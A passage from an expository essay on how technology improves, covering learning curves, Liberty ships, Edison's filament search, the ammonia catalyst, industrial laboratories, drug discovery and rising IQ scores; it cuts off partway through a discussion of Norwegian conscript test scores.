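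An increase from 9 to 12 means a quarter less labour for the same yarn. On Wright's curve, a fall of that size takes less than one and a half doublings of cumulative output, so individual practice cannot explain a fall in costs that continues through ten doublings. Bessen's weavers also took months, not decades, to learn to watch more looms. If costs keep falling for longer than that, something besides the skill of individual workers must be changing.

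The best-known example is a steelworks at Horndal in Sweden. The economist Erik Lundberg reported in 1961 that output per hour there had risen by about 2 per cent a year for fifteen years, or about 35 per cent in total, though the owners had made no significant new investment. Economists call this the Horndal effect, and many took it as proof that people learn simply by producing. But the figures don't show what people at Horndal learned. Better maintenance, a rearranged workflow, purer materials, a faster pace of work, and repairs or replacements too small to be recorded as investment would all have raised output per hour.

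Kenneth Arrow used both Wright and Horndal in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962). Economists at the time usually treated technical progress as something that arrived at a steady rate from outside the economy. Arrow wanted to explain it by what firms did. He argued that repeating the same task soon stops teaching anything, and that people go on learning only if they keep meeting new problems. His measure of experience was therefore all the investment an economy had ever made, since each new machine changes the conditions of production. In his model, the labour needed to run a new machine is:

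labour per unit of output = a × G^(−n)

G is total past investment, a is a constant, and n has the same role as b in Wright's curve. In the model, machine makers build what they have learned into the next machine, and a machine never improves after it is installed. The model therefore cannot explain Horndal, where old equipment became more productive. It better fits cotton spinning, where most of the gain came from successive mules.

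In Arrow's model, a firm that buys a machine adds to the experience that every later machine maker can use, but nobody pays the firm for that. Firms therefore invest less than would be best for the economy as a whole. The Cornish investors partly avoided this problem by owning shares in one another's mines.

### The Liberty ships

During the Second World War, American shipyards built about 2,700 Liberty ships, cargo vessels of one standard design. The first took about eight months to build, but by the middle of the war the average was about six weeks. Allan Searle of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics calculated in 1945 that each time a yard doubled the number of ships it had built, the labour needed per ship fell by 12 to 24 per cent, depending on the yard. Because many yards made the same product in the same few years, economists often cited Liberty ships as the clearest case of learning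 by doing.

The yards were also buying equipment, and earlier estimates relied on poor data about it. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used wartime records in the National Archives to measure this investment. Including it changed the estimated rate of learning considerably, because some of the apparent learning had come from cranes, tools and other capital.

A made-up example shows how large this error can be. Suppose labour per ship falls by 20 per cent with each doubling, so output per worker rises by 25 per cent. Suppose also that equipment per worker rises by 30 per cent over the same doubling, and that capital's share is 0.3, as in the growth-accounting example. The extra equipment alone would raise output per worker by about 8 per cent. The remaining rise of about 15 per cent corresponds to a fall in labour per ship of only 13 per cent, so an economist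 who left out the equipment would overstate the learning rate by about half.

Thompson also found evidence that yards had gained some of their speed by lowering quality. Cracks in the welded hulls were a serious problem, and a few ships broke in two. When progress is measured in hours per ship, faster work counts as progress even if the welds are worse.

Some of the gain was real learning, and it seems to have lasted. Earlier researchers had concluded that this learning was quickly lost, but Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used better data and found much less forgetting, possibly none. Wartime yards were always losing workers and hiring new ones, so much of the knowledge was probably in the layout of the yard, the order of the work and the written procedures, which an able newcomer could use without having worked them out.

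### How random search can produce the curve

None of this explains why costs should fall by a roughly constant percentage with each doubling. The economist John Muth offered one explanation in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* (1986). Like the millwright discussed earlier, a producer in his model searches at random and keeps the best method found so far. The more it produces, the more trials it makes. Muth also modeled the size of each improvement.

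Suppose a method has three parts, and its cost depends on whichever part turns out worst. A random attempt gives each part a cost anywhere between 0 and 100, with equal chances. The probability that all three come in below 50 is one in eight, and below 10 it is one in a thousand. The general rule is:

chance that a trial costs less than c = (c ÷ 100)³

The cost of the cheapest method found in m trials is typically proportional to m^(−1/3). Doubling the number of trials therefore cuts the cost by about 21 per cent, which is almost exactly Wright's figure.

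Improvements become rare, as they did for the millwright, averaging about seven in every ten doublings. But each successful trial cuts the cost by a quarter on average, whether the current cost is 80 or 8. Because both averages stay the same, the cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling.

The number of parts that must go right together determines how fast the cost falls. With ten parts instead of three, each doubling would cut the cost by less than 7 per cent. That may be one reason why complicated products often improve slowly, and why it helps to design a machine so that people can change one part without disrupting the others. The curve also flattens if the cost has a minimum that no method can get below, such as the price of the metal in an engine.

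In Muth's model, costs follow the experience curve even though nobody understands the product. An experience curve in an industry is therefore not evidence that its people reasoned well. It isn't evidence of blind search either, because engineers who understood their product could produce the same curve with fewer trials.

### Experience or the passage of time

An experience curve can also appear when experience has no effect on costs. If an industry's output grows by 26 per cent a year, its cumulative output soon grows at the same rate and doubles every three years. A 20 per cent fall in cost per doubling then looks the same as a fall of 7 per cent a year. Costs might be falling at that rate because of better materials, new science or improvements in other industries, none of which depend on how many units this industry has made. As long as growth is steady, no statistical method can distinguish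 between the two explanations using those figures alone.

Causation can also run from cost to output. When falling costs make a product cheaper, people buy more of it, and cumulative output rises. A plot of cost against cumulative output slopes downward either way.

War production helps with both problems. Governments ordered tanks and aircraft because they needed them, whatever the price, and the orders rose and fell abruptly. Across military products in the Second World War, growing experience and the passage of time each accounted for roughly half of the fall in cost. So production seems to lower costs, but by much less than the simple curve suggests.

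Firms that ignored the difference could lose money. In the late 1960s the Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, began telling clients that total costs typically fell by 20 to 30 per cent with each doubling of experience. A firm could therefore sell cheaply at first, outproduce its rivals and end up with the lowest costs. But if half the fall would have happened anyway, or if rivals can copy what the leader learns, much of that advantage disappears.

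Following one learning curve too far carries a further danger, which William Abernathy and Kenneth Wayne described in *Limits of the Learning Curve* (1974) using Ford's Model T. For well over a decade, the car's price fell by about 15 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output, as Ford increasingly built its factories around a single design. When buyers began to want a different kind of car, Ford had to close its plants for months in 1927 to prepare for the Model A. The Cornish engineers seem to have been less exposed to this danger. Most of them followed Trevithick's layout, but a few kept building two-cylinder engines, so engineers in the district never stopped testing alternatives.

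### Improvement without understanding in the laboratory

History cannot show what was in the engineers' minds, but experimenters can at least ask people what they understand. Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi reported such an experiment in 2019, in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*. They gave participants a wheel with four spokes and a weight that could slide along each spoke. Participants had to place the weights so that the wheel rolled down a one-metre sloping track as fast as possible.

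Weights close to the hub make the wheel easier to turn, while a weight further out in the right place gives it a better start. The fastest arrangement is a compromise between the two, which is hard to work out without some physics.

Participants worked in 14 chains of five. Each person had five attempts, then passed their last two arrangements and their speeds to the next person. Between the first person's first attempt and the fifth person's last, the average speed rose from about 124 metres an hour to about 146, a gain of 18 per cent. Derex and colleagues also showed everyone pairs of wheels and asked which would be faster. People at the end of a chain did no better than people at the start.

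In another 14 chains, participants also wrote down their theory of how the wheel worked for the next person, but their wheels ended up no faster. Most of the theories covered only one of the two effects, and people who received such a theory tended to experiment with that effect and overlook the other. Palmer's limit on the steam engine could have similarly narrowed the experiments of any Cornish engineer who believed it.

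François Osiurak and colleagues disputed the conclusion in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (2021). They repeated part of the experiment, and again the wheels became faster along the chains, but this time participants' understanding improved too. Osiurak argues that people reason about how a design's parts act on one another rather than copying it blindly, and that inheriting a good design gives them something to reason about.

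The two results conflict on whether understanding increased, and the answer depends heavily on how one tests for it. Someone may have a useful feel for the wheel and still fail to predict which of two unfamiliar wheels is faster. Even if Osiurak and colleagues are right that understanding rose, better wheels may have caused the increase rather than resulted from it, since a person who receives a fast wheel can learn by looking at it. Derex and colleagues have the stronger case on the narrower point that people can improve a device without being able to explain it, but their experiment does not rule out that reasoning helped participants choose what to try.

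The wheel is also unusually easy to improve by trial. A run takes about 25 seconds, costs nothing and gives a clear number. A Cornish engine ran day and night under heavy strain, and Nuvolari points out that the effects of a changed valve or beam might not show until the engine had run for a long time. Changing one part often meant changing others too. Even with the *Reporter*, an engineer might see the results of only a few dozen trials in his working life, so he had far more to gain than the people in the laboratory from knowing which designs were not worth building.

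## Engineers, laboratories and large-scale testing, 1800–2010s

The Cornish engineers designed engines for a living, which hardly anyone in Britain had done a century earlier. Over the next two hundred years, inventing became a paid occupation, and large firms then organised it in laboratories. Some of these laboratories ran more trials in a week than a Cornish engineer might see in his working life.

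### Inventing becomes an occupation

The economist Walker Hanlon traced this change in *The Rise of the Engineer* (2022), a later version of which appeared in the Economic Journal in 2025. He took 11,243 British patents from 1700 to 1849, matched by hand those belonging to the same person, and grouped the 8,328 inventors by the occupation they gave. Engineers were almost absent before 1760, but their share of patents grew as no other occupation's did, to about 10 per cent in the first decade of the nineteenth century, 20 per cent by the 1840s and just under 30 per cent by the 1860s.

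Most of the prominent engineers had served an apprenticeship, often as carpenters or joiners, and the word "engineer" did not yet imply an engineering degree. Their main work was designing and inventing things, while a manufacturer who took out a patent usually wanted to improve his own product, a difference that can be seen in Hanlon's averages.

| Occupation | Patents per inventor | Technology categories per inventor |
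|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 2.07 | 2.46 |
| Chemical manufacturers | 1.59 | 1.74 |
| Gentry | 1.57 | 1.82 |
| Machinery and tool makers | 1.47 | 1.55 |
| Textile manufacturers | 1.46 | 1.39 |

The British Patent Office sorted patents into 147 categories, and even engineers patented in only a tiny fraction of them. Engineers covered more categories than other inventors partly because they held more patents, since each of their patents covered no more categories than anyone else's. But engineers often moved to a different field for their second invention, whereas textile manufacturers usually stayed with textiles.

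Engineers' patents seem to have been better too. After 1852 a patent holder had to pay £50, more than a worker earned in a year, to keep a patent in force beyond three years. Holders paid this fee for only 18 per cent of patents, but the share was nearly 5 percentage points higher for patents with an engineer among the inventors, after allowing for the year and the type of technology. Engineers were also more likely to share a patent with someone else.

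To test whether abler people simply became engineers, Hanlon followed inventors who changed how they described themselves. Joseph Bramah, for example, patented as a cabinet maker in 1778, later as an engine maker, and from 1795 as an engineer, after which he invented a planing machine, a machine for numbering banknotes and a fountain pen. Inventors like him produced between 0.07 and 0.27 more patents a year once they called themselves engineers. The average for everyone with at least two patents was 0.32 a year. The range is wide because inventors entered the data as engineers only when they took out a patent, which inflates the count for their first year as engineers.

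This evidence is unusually useful because a man's cognitive ability presumably stayed the same when his job title changed. It suggests that working full time on invention raised output by itself. However, people may have started calling themselves engineers because their inventions were already going well.

Hanlon found a similar change in the building of bridges, docks and canals. Between 1600 and 1760, about three quarters of major British projects had a chief engineer who had never run one before. Charles Labelye had not led a major project when Parliament chose him to build Westminster Bridge, the most expensive project of its time. After 1760 the share with first-time chief engineers fell to about 35 per cent, and most of these engineers had worked under an experienced one. Smeaton, who did the water-wheel experiments, ran 18 major projects in the second half of the eighteenth century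 and trained five engineers who went on to run their own.

In France engineers also patented more than other inventors, but their share of patents did not rise before the mid-1840s. Hanlon suggests that although France had good engineering schools, the state trained engineers mainly for public and military works, and few people made a living by inventing for industry.

Hanlon explains the growth that followed by applying Adam Smith's division of labour to invention. People who invent full time get better at it, but they have to give up other work, which is worthwhile only if they have enough existing knowledge to build on and some way to profit from the result. An economy may therefore go on for centuries with occasional inventions by people doing other jobs, then grow faster once specialists can support themselves. He presents this as one possible mechanism, and his data cannot show how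 much of Britain's growth it produced.

### Edison's search for a filament

Thomas Edison took specialisation further by employing other people to invent with him. Invention & Technology's *New Light on Edison's Light* points out that popular history has two contradictory pictures of him. In one, he tries thousands of substances until one glows. In the other, he is a modern research manager who plans a complete lighting system and leaves the details to educated staff. His work on the electric lamp at Menlo Park, New Jersey, from 1878 to 1880 supports parts of both pictures.

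An incandescent lamp passes a current through a thin filament until it glows. Edison wanted to light whole districts from a central station, so the copper wires to the lamps would be a large part of the cost. If a lamp has a resistance of 1 ohm and its wires 0.1 ohm, the wires waste about 9 per cent of the power. The wires to a 100-ohm lamp can have a resistance of 10 ohms and waste the same share, so they need only a hundredth as much copper, though the voltage has to be ten times as high to give the same light. Edison therefore knew that he needed a high-resistance filament, which ruled out many of the lamps other inventors had tried.

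The mathematician Francis Upton helped Edison with such calculations. The historian Paul Israel describes how Edison's backers paid for a large machine shop that could build generators as well as lamps, so his staff could test every part of the system.

Edison knew what the filament had to do, but not what to make it from. He spent a year on metals before turning to carbon in the autumn of 1879, according to the Thomas A. Edison Papers, an archive project at Rutgers University. Platinum was the leading metal, but according to the magazine Works in Progress, it would have cost too much at the scale he had in mind. Carbon is cheap and withstands greater heat, but it burns up in air. The work on platinum had already led his team to build much better vacuum pumps, and carbon could last in a good vacuum.

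On 22 October 1879 Edison's assistant Charles Batchelor recorded a lamp with a filament of carbonised thread, followed by a list of other materials the team had carbonised and tried. When a material showed promise, Edison wrote "T.A." beside it, for "Try Again". The National Park Service's *Beehives of Invention* reports that ordinary cotton thread received this mark after an unsatisfactory first test.

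The team moved on to cardboard and then bamboo in 1880. Examining the materials still guided the search. In a note of 13 July 1880, Batchelor listed tests of bamboo, cane, paper and bast (a plant fibre), measurements of the fibres' length, and an order for six bamboos that Edison wanted to study under a microscope. Edison sent people around the world to find the best kind, though the Science Museum Group's *Light-bulb, filament carbon E.S. cap* says a suitable supply from Japan was easy to arrange. His lamps used bamboo for years.

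Nobody knows how many filaments Edison's team tried. The blog Brandywine Books cites the Edison Museum's figure of over 6,000 plant materials, an 1890 interview in which Edison spoke of 3,000 theories, and the Edison Papers' view that nobody kept count. Another blog, *Electric lights in England* (2015), gives 2,774 experiments for bamboo alone and traces the number to a newsletter about the Edison Papers. The firmest evidence is a transcribed log from 1880 at the New York Botanical Garden, which covers 361 lamp tests, numbered 974 to 1334. A total in the thousands is therefore believable, but the exact figures are not reliable.

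### The ammonia catalyst

The counts are better for ammonia, the starting point for nitrogen fertiliser and explosives. The air is mostly nitrogen, but its atoms come in tightly bound pairs that plants can't use. Around 1900 several chemists were trying to combine nitrogen with hydrogen:

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

The double arrow means the reaction runs both ways. Ammonia forms and breaks up at the same time, and eventually the two rates balance. A catalyst helps the gases reach this balance faster, but it can't change where the balance lies. In 1900 the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald thought he had made ammonia by passing the gases over iron. Carl Bosch, a young chemist at the German firm BASF, found that the nitrogen had come from the iron.

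Fritz Haber in Karlsruhe measured the balance between ammonia and the nitrogen and hydrogen that form it. Heat speeds up the reaction but favours the break-up of ammonia, so at 600°C and ordinary pressure only about 0.05 per cent of the gas is ammonia. Pressure helps because four molecules of nitrogen and hydrogen form only two of ammonia. While ammonia's share is small, it rises roughly in proportion to pressure, and at 200 times atmospheric pressure it reaches about 8 per cent. This was enough because Haber could cool the gas to remove the ammonia and recirculate the rest.

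BASF knew from his results where to search. At ordinary pressure and 600°C, no catalyst could have produced more than a trace of ammonia, however many were tested. In terms of the bookkeeping formula, chemistry had raised the chance of success from almost zero to a level high enough to justify paying for the tests.

But chemists had no theory that predicted which catalyst would work. When Haber demonstrated his process in 1909, his best catalysts were osmium, of which the world had only about 100 kilograms, and uranium, which traces of oxygen and water spoiled. Alwin Mittasch led BASF's search for a cheaper catalyst. His colleague Georg Stern designed small high-pressure reactors that held about two grams of catalyst in a cartridge, so that a worker could change samples quickly and run many reactors side by side.

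In November 1909, Mittasch's group found that a sample of magnetite, an iron ore from northern Sweden, worked far better as a catalyst than the pure iron they had tried. Mittasch guessed that impurities in the ore were responsible. His group then added substances to pure iron, one at a time and in combination, and noted which improved the catalyst and which, like sulphur, ruined it. By 1912 they had tried about 2,500 catalysts in some 6,500 tests. The best were iron with small amounts of aluminium oxide and potassium compounds, and manufacturers still use similar catalysts.

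BASF opened its first ammonia plant at Oppau in 1913 and kept testing catalysts until it had run roughly 20,000 tests. Chemists learned in detail how the catalyst works only much later. From the 1970s Gerhard Ertl showed that the slow step is the splitting of nitrogen molecules on the iron surface. Potassium makes this splitting easier, and aluminium oxide stops the iron grains from merging. In 2007 Ertl won a Nobel prize for his work on surfaces, nearly a century after Mittasch's group had found the catalyst.

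The ammonia search therefore depended on both reasoning and trial and error. Haber's measurements made the tests worth doing and Mittasch's guess about impurities narrowed them, but thousands were still necessary. BASF ran the 6,500 tests in less than three years, or roughly 50 a week, which also required machinery that an individual workshop could not have built.

### Industrial laboratories in the United States

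BASF already had a research laboratory in the 1870s. American firms were slower to recognize the value of one. In 1885 the head of the patent department at American Bell, the telephone company, wrote that it "never will pay commercially, to keep an establishment of professional inventors". Bell's successor, AT&T, later ran Bell Labs, where scientists invented the transistor.

To measure how invention changed, Hartog, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2024), in *Inventing Modern Invention*, digitised US patent office yearbooks covering about 1.6 million patents from 1856 to 1953. They matched the inventors to census records and the patents' owners to surveys of industrial laboratories. Most of their analysis stops in 1945, but they used other databases to follow some of the trends to 2000, with a gap from 1969 to 1975.

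Until the early 1920s, mechanics and other manual workers dominated American invention, and the share of patents with more than one inventor was flat or falling. Then the share of patents from engineers and the share from teams both rose quickly. By the 1940s engineers accounted for 25 per cent of patents, though they were only 0.7 per cent of the labour force. Their rise came about a century later than in Britain. Almost all the growth in teamwork took place inside firms, especially those with laboratories, which by the 1940s produced over 40 per cent of team patents.

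Teams of inventors still usually had only two people, but their occupations and relationships changed. In the nineteenth century, a typical pair was a machinist and a factory operative, and many co-inventors shared a surname. After 1920, a pair was more often two engineers, or a chemist and a chemical engineer. Hartog and colleagues think that sharing an employer replaced the need for family trust, so people could choose partners for their skills.

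A patent counted as novel if it was the first to list a particular combination of the technology classes that the patent office assigns. Between 1856 and 1945, 5.4 per cent of patents were novel by this measure. The share was 3.3 percentage points higher for teams in firms with laboratories than for lone independent inventors who were not engineers. Independent teams did no better than those lone inventors. So something about the laboratory, rather than teamwork alone, explains the higher share, such as its equipment or its choice of problems or people.

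Part of the team effects came from the choice of field, since they shrank by about a third when Hartog and colleagues compared patents within the same broad technology and year. A new combination is not necessarily useful, though patents that a separate study identified as breakthroughs were 84 per cent more likely to contain one.

Patent records don't measure ability, so they can't show directly whether laboratories succeeded by hiring cleverer people. But laboratories drew on a narrower pool of people while producing more novel patents. Women's share of laboratory inventors in the 1940s was about a seventh of their already tiny share of independent inventors, and the share of immigrants fell faster in firms and laboratories than outside them. This favours training and organisation as the explanation for laboratories' success, though a laboratory could still have picked the ablest people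 from the narrower pool.

Later inventors also had more to learn. Among inventors born before 1880, the young used at least as many technologies per patent as their elders. Those born later started with fewer and older technologies, and overtook their older colleagues only in their thirties.

The Complexity Science Hub's *Industrial Research Labs Were Invented in Europe*, a summary from one of the researchers' institutes, says that the older system of craft invention "had a ceiling". This is close to Mokyr's argument that tinkering eventually stops producing progress without new knowledge of nature. The data partly fit this argument, since the share of novel patents fell in the late nineteenth century and then rose from 1920 to 1950. But these are correlations, and Hartog and colleagues say they can't tell whether new science, better education or company strategy came first.

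The advantage also did not last. New combinations became rarer again from the 1950s, and by the last quarter of the century teams in firms produced fewer of them than independent teams did. Hartog and colleagues suggest that large teams are hard to coordinate. A team of ten has 45 working relationships to manage, compared with one in a team of two.

### Hindsight and TRACES

By the 1960s the American government was funding a great deal of research, and officials wanted to know what it was producing. Two studies traced finished technologies back to the work they depended on.

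The Department of Defense began Project Hindsight in 1963, and Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson reported the results in *Project Hindsight* (1967). Teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 weapons systems, including missiles, a transport aircraft and a nuclear warhead, and looked for the pieces of research and development that had made each one better or cheaper than its predecessor. The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, then paid for its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), known as TRACES. It traced five civilian innovations, including the contraceptive pill, the video recorder and the electron microscope.

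| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Department of Defense | National Science Foundation |
| Technologies | 20 weapons systems | 5 innovations |
| Main period searched | About 20 years | About 50 years, sometimes longer |
| Events found | 710 | 341 |
| Research with no practical aim | 0.3% | 70% |
| Research aimed at a practical need | 8.7% | 20% |
| Development and engineering | 91% | 10% |

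The categories do not match exactly, but reclassifying the research could not close the gap between 0.3 and 70 per cent. Much of the disagreement comes from how far back each study looked. TRACES found that research without a practical aim was most frequent 20 to 30 years before an innovation, and that about nine tenths of it was complete ten years before. A study that mostly stops at 20 years will therefore miss the peak. Sherwin and Isenson knew this, and accepted that undirected science had been immensely valuable over longer periods.

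The definition of an event mattered as much. Hindsight counted only what made a new system better than the one it replaced. If both the old missile and the new one depended on Newton's mechanics and Maxwell's theory of electricity, Hindsight counted neither theory. By the same rule, a comparison between Newcomen's engine and Watt's would leave out the discovery that air has weight. TRACES counted whatever an innovation had depended on, which allowed it to include much older knowledge.

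Each study's cases also suited its sponsor. Weapons systems combine many known components, whereas an electron microscope could hardly exist without physics. Both studies gave every event equal weight, so splitting one discovery into five papers would raise the score for science. Because both began with successes, neither could measure how much research had led nowhere. They are best read as answers to different questions. Hindsight shows that most improvement over 20 years comes from engineering, while TRACES shows that the engineers used knowledge that others had often produced without the application in mind.

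Databases now let researchers trace far more technologies without choosing them by hand. In *The dual frontier* (2017), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones followed the citations linking 4.8 million American patents to 32 million scientific articles. They found that 61 per cent of patents led back to an article, and 80 per cent of articles that had been cited at least once led forward to a patent. Most links were indirect, typically passing through two to four citations. These results support TRACES on how far science reaches into technology, and they also show that 39 per cent of patents had no citation link to an article. However, a citation can be a formality, and an inventor can use science learned at school without citing it.

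### Screening and reasoning in drug discovery

Medicine allows a closer comparison of the two ways of searching, because researchers usually publish how they found a drug. In phenotypic screening, they give many compounds to cells, tissues or animals and keep those that have the desired effect, whether or not anyone knows why. In target-based discovery, they first choose a molecule in the body, usually a protein, that they believe matters in the disease, then look for a drug that acts on it.

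David Swinney and Jason Anthony compared phenotypic screening with target-based discovery in *How were new medicines discovered?* (2011). They found that 75 of the drugs the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 1999 and 2008 were "first in class", meaning that they worked through a new molecular mechanism. Of these, 50 were small molecules, the kind of compound usually found in a pill. Phenotypic screening had produced 28 of the 50 and target-based discovery 17, while the other five were based on natural substances. Among drugs that followed an existing mechanism, target-based discovery had produced 83 and phenotypic screening 30.

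That pattern makes sense because targeting a protein is much less risky once one drug has shown that acting on it helps patients. For a new mechanism, the theory of the disease may be wrong, but a test on living cells can still find a useful compound.

Jörg Eder, Richard Sedrani and Christian Wiesmann, then at the drug company Novartis, got nearly the opposite result in *The discovery of first-in-class drugs* (2014). They extended the period to 2013 and counted 113 first-in-class drugs, of which 78 were target-based and only eight came from phenotypic screening. The longer period explains part of the difference, since a drug can take well over a decade to reach the market and target-based methods were fairly new in the 1990s. But much of the difference again came from definitions. Their 78 included 33 biologics, such as antibodies, which Swinney and Anthony had counted separately. They also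 classified 25 drugs separately because chemists had developed them by modifying a compound with known effects, whereas Swinney and Anthony defined phenotypic screening more broadly.

In *Is Target-Based Drug Discovery Efficient?* (2023), Arash Sadri reviewed about 32,000 articles and patents and concluded that target-based tests had found only 9.4 per cent of all approved small-molecule drugs. His count covers 150 years, however, and nobody could have used the method for much of that time.

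These counts leave out failures, so they don't give success rates. If both methods produced the same number of drugs but firms spent ten times as much on one, that method would have performed much worse. Target-based discovery also often combines reasoning with large-scale testing. Firms choose a protein by reasoning and then use robots to test a million compounds against it, much as Mittasch tested iron catalysts after Haber had set the conditions.

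Robots and other tools made each test much cheaper, yet the cost of a new drug kept rising. Jack Scannell and colleagues showed in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012) that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, an 80-fold fall in total. During part of that period, a chemist's output of new compounds rose about 800-fold, and DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster.

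Some of the causes have little to do with searching. A new drug has to improve on existing good drugs, most of which are now cheap. Regulators ask for more evidence than they did in 1950, and in good years companies added staff and projects without much thought. Scannell and colleagues also blamed the industry's faith in testing huge numbers of compounds against single proteins.

Cheap laboratory tests can pass mostly useless compounds, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 compounds would help patients, and a test passes all of these and 1 per cent of the rest. Among 100,000 compounds, it passes 100 effective ones and 999 ineffective ones, so only 9 per cent of those that pass are effective. Testing a million compounds gives ten times as many candidates, but still only 9 per cent are effective. If the test wrongly passes only 0.1 per cent of ineffective compounds, half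 the candidates are effective. Because trials in patients cost more than laboratory tests, the better test is worth far more than the extra compounds.

Scannell and Jim Bosley made this argument formally in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016). They calculated that raising the correlation between a laboratory test and the result in patients by 0.1, say from 0.5 to 0.6, can matter more than testing ten times as many compounds. They suspect that the industry used up its best tests early, because there is less need for a test once it has led to good drugs for a disease. The diseases left would be those with poor tests, such as Alzheimer's.

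The decline may have ended. In *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), Michael Ringel, Scannell and colleagues reported that the number of new drugs per dollar stopped falling around 2010 and then rose somewhat. ("Eroom" is "Moore" backwards, after the law of steadily improving computer chips.) They attributed much of the improvement to better information about which targets matter in human disease, though companies had also moved towards rare diseases, where trials are smaller. Costs have stayed high since. The consultancy Deloitte estimated in 2025 that 20 large companies spent an average of $2.23 billion for each new drug in 2024, up from $2.12 billion a year earlier.

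Human genetics is the clearest case of understanding that improves a drug's odds of success. If people born with a weak version of a protein rarely get a disease, a drug that blocks the protein may well prevent it. Eric Minikel and colleagues found in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (2024) that drugs with such genetic support were 2.6 times as likely as those without it to get from the first human trials to approval. AstraZeneca's experience also supports the value of understanding. After 2010 the company ran fewer projects and required stronger evidence about each target, and its scientists reported in 2018 that the share of drug candidates completing the last stage of trials had risen from 4 to 19 per cent.

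## Test scores, schooling and the number of researchers since 1900

AstraZeneca's improvement did not require cleverer scientists. Researchers have been able to study mental ability more directly since 1905, when the French psychologists Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published the first widely used intelligence test. Schools and armies have since tested many millions of people. If rising mental ability drove technological progress, test scores should have risen as technology advanced, and people with higher scores should invent more than others with the same opportunities.

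### A century of rising scores

Each time a publisher updates an IQ test, it tries the test on a new reference group and resets the average to 100, which hides any change between generations. In the 1980s James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, measured that change by comparing results on old and new tests. Reason's *People Are Getting Dumber* recounts his finding that Americans gained 14 points between 1932 and 1978. Someone who scored 100 in 1978 would have scored about 114 against the people of 1932. Psychologists call this rise the Flynn effect.

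*One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined 271 samples covering almost four million people in 31 countries. Scores on tests of all-round ability rose by 0.28 points a year between 1909 and 2013, or almost 30 points in total. Scores rose by 0.41 points a year on "fluid" tests, which set puzzles that need little knowledge, such as completing a pattern of shapes, and by 0.21 on "crystallised" tests of vocabulary and general knowledge.

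Fluid scores rose unevenly, by 0.93 points a year from 1924 to 1935, 0.20 from 1938 to 1952, 0.43 from 1952 to 1985, and 0.22 after 1985. Crystallised scores had almost stopped rising by the late 1980s.

Longer schooling is the most obvious cause of the rise in scores. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018) that an extra year of education raises scores by 1 to 5 points. But schooling should help most with knowledge, and scores on knowledge tests rose only half as fast as scores on puzzles. Scores also rose among infants, who have had no schooling.

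Better food and less disease probably also raised test scores, since the brain uses about a third of a ten-year-old's energy. This fits the slump in gains during the Second World War, but it fits less well with adults gaining more than children, since good health in infancy should have helped both about equally.

Other causes can explain only part of the rise. Removing lead from petrol and paint may have added 4 or 5 points in the United States, but only since the 1970s. Television and computers came too late to explain the fast gains of the 1920s, and scores in rural Kenya rose by 1.8 points a year between 1984 and 1998, when people there had little modern technology. People may also have become more willing to guess on multiple-choice tests.

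William Dickens and Flynn suggested how small causes could have large effects. In their account, a child who reasons slightly better ends up in more demanding company, improves further, and makes that company more demanding for everyone else. No one had tested this idea directly when Pietschnig and Voracek reviewed it. They favour a combination of better schooling, better nutrition and less disease as the explanation. Richer countries can better afford all three, and crystallised scores rose faster where output per person grew faster, so economic growth probably caused some of the rise in test scores.

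### Whether general ability rose

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists infer from this that the tests share a common factor, called general ability, or *g*. If *g* had risen, scores should have improved most on the tests that depend on it most.

Pietschnig and Voracek found the opposite, but their result relies on the debatable assumption, taken from an earlier study, that fluid tests depend on *g* the least. Many psychologists consider pattern puzzles, a type of fluid test, among the best measures of *g*. If they are right, the same gains would suggest that *g* had risen.

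Norway provides better evidence, because its armed forces have given young men much the same three tests since 1954: pattern puzzles, word similarities and arithmetic. In *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025) found that men with the same general ability got different scores on the tests in different years. The rise up to 1993 came mostly from the puzzles, and the later decline came mostly from words and arithmetic. Nordmo and colleagues concluded that neither change reflected a change in general ability. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports that scores in Austria rose between 2005 and 2018 while the factor common to the tests weakened.

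Flynn at first doubted that the gains in test scores were gains in intelligence. In *Massive IQ Gains in 14 Nations* (1987), he noted that Dutch 18-year-olds had gained about 20 points on pattern puzzles between 1952 and 1982. If their whole distribution of ability had moved up that far, the share scoring above 150 by the old standard would have grown more than fiftyfold. But nobody had noticed a large increase in geniuses in the Netherlands, and the yearly number of patents had fallen.

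But the top of the distribution may have moved less than the average. Researchers have found that scores became less spread out in several countries, perhaps because the lowest scorers gained most. If the Dutch average rose by 20 points while the standard deviation shrank from 15 to 12, the share above 150 would have grown about fourteenfold. That increase is still large enough for Flynn's doubt to apply, but a change in the average is a poor predictor of the number of exceptional people.

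Flynn later thought that people had improved at particular kinds of abstract problem-solving, but not in intelligence as such. These skills could still matter for technology, because an engineer who is better at following diagrams and abstract rules may design better machines even if *g* has not changed.

### Norwegian brothers and the decline in scores

The average test score of Norwegian conscripts rose from 99.5 for men born in 1962 to 102.3 for those born in 1975, then fell to 99.4 for those born in 1989. Some researchers attributed the decline to genes. They thought less able parents were having more children, and that better schools and health had previously hidden the effect on scores.

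Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg tested this explanation in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018) by comparing brothers. Brothers inherit their genes from the same two parents, so there is no reason to expect younger brothers to inherit worse ones than older brothers. If scores fell because the mix of families had changed, the national average would decline, but there would be no similar decline from older to younger brothers within families.

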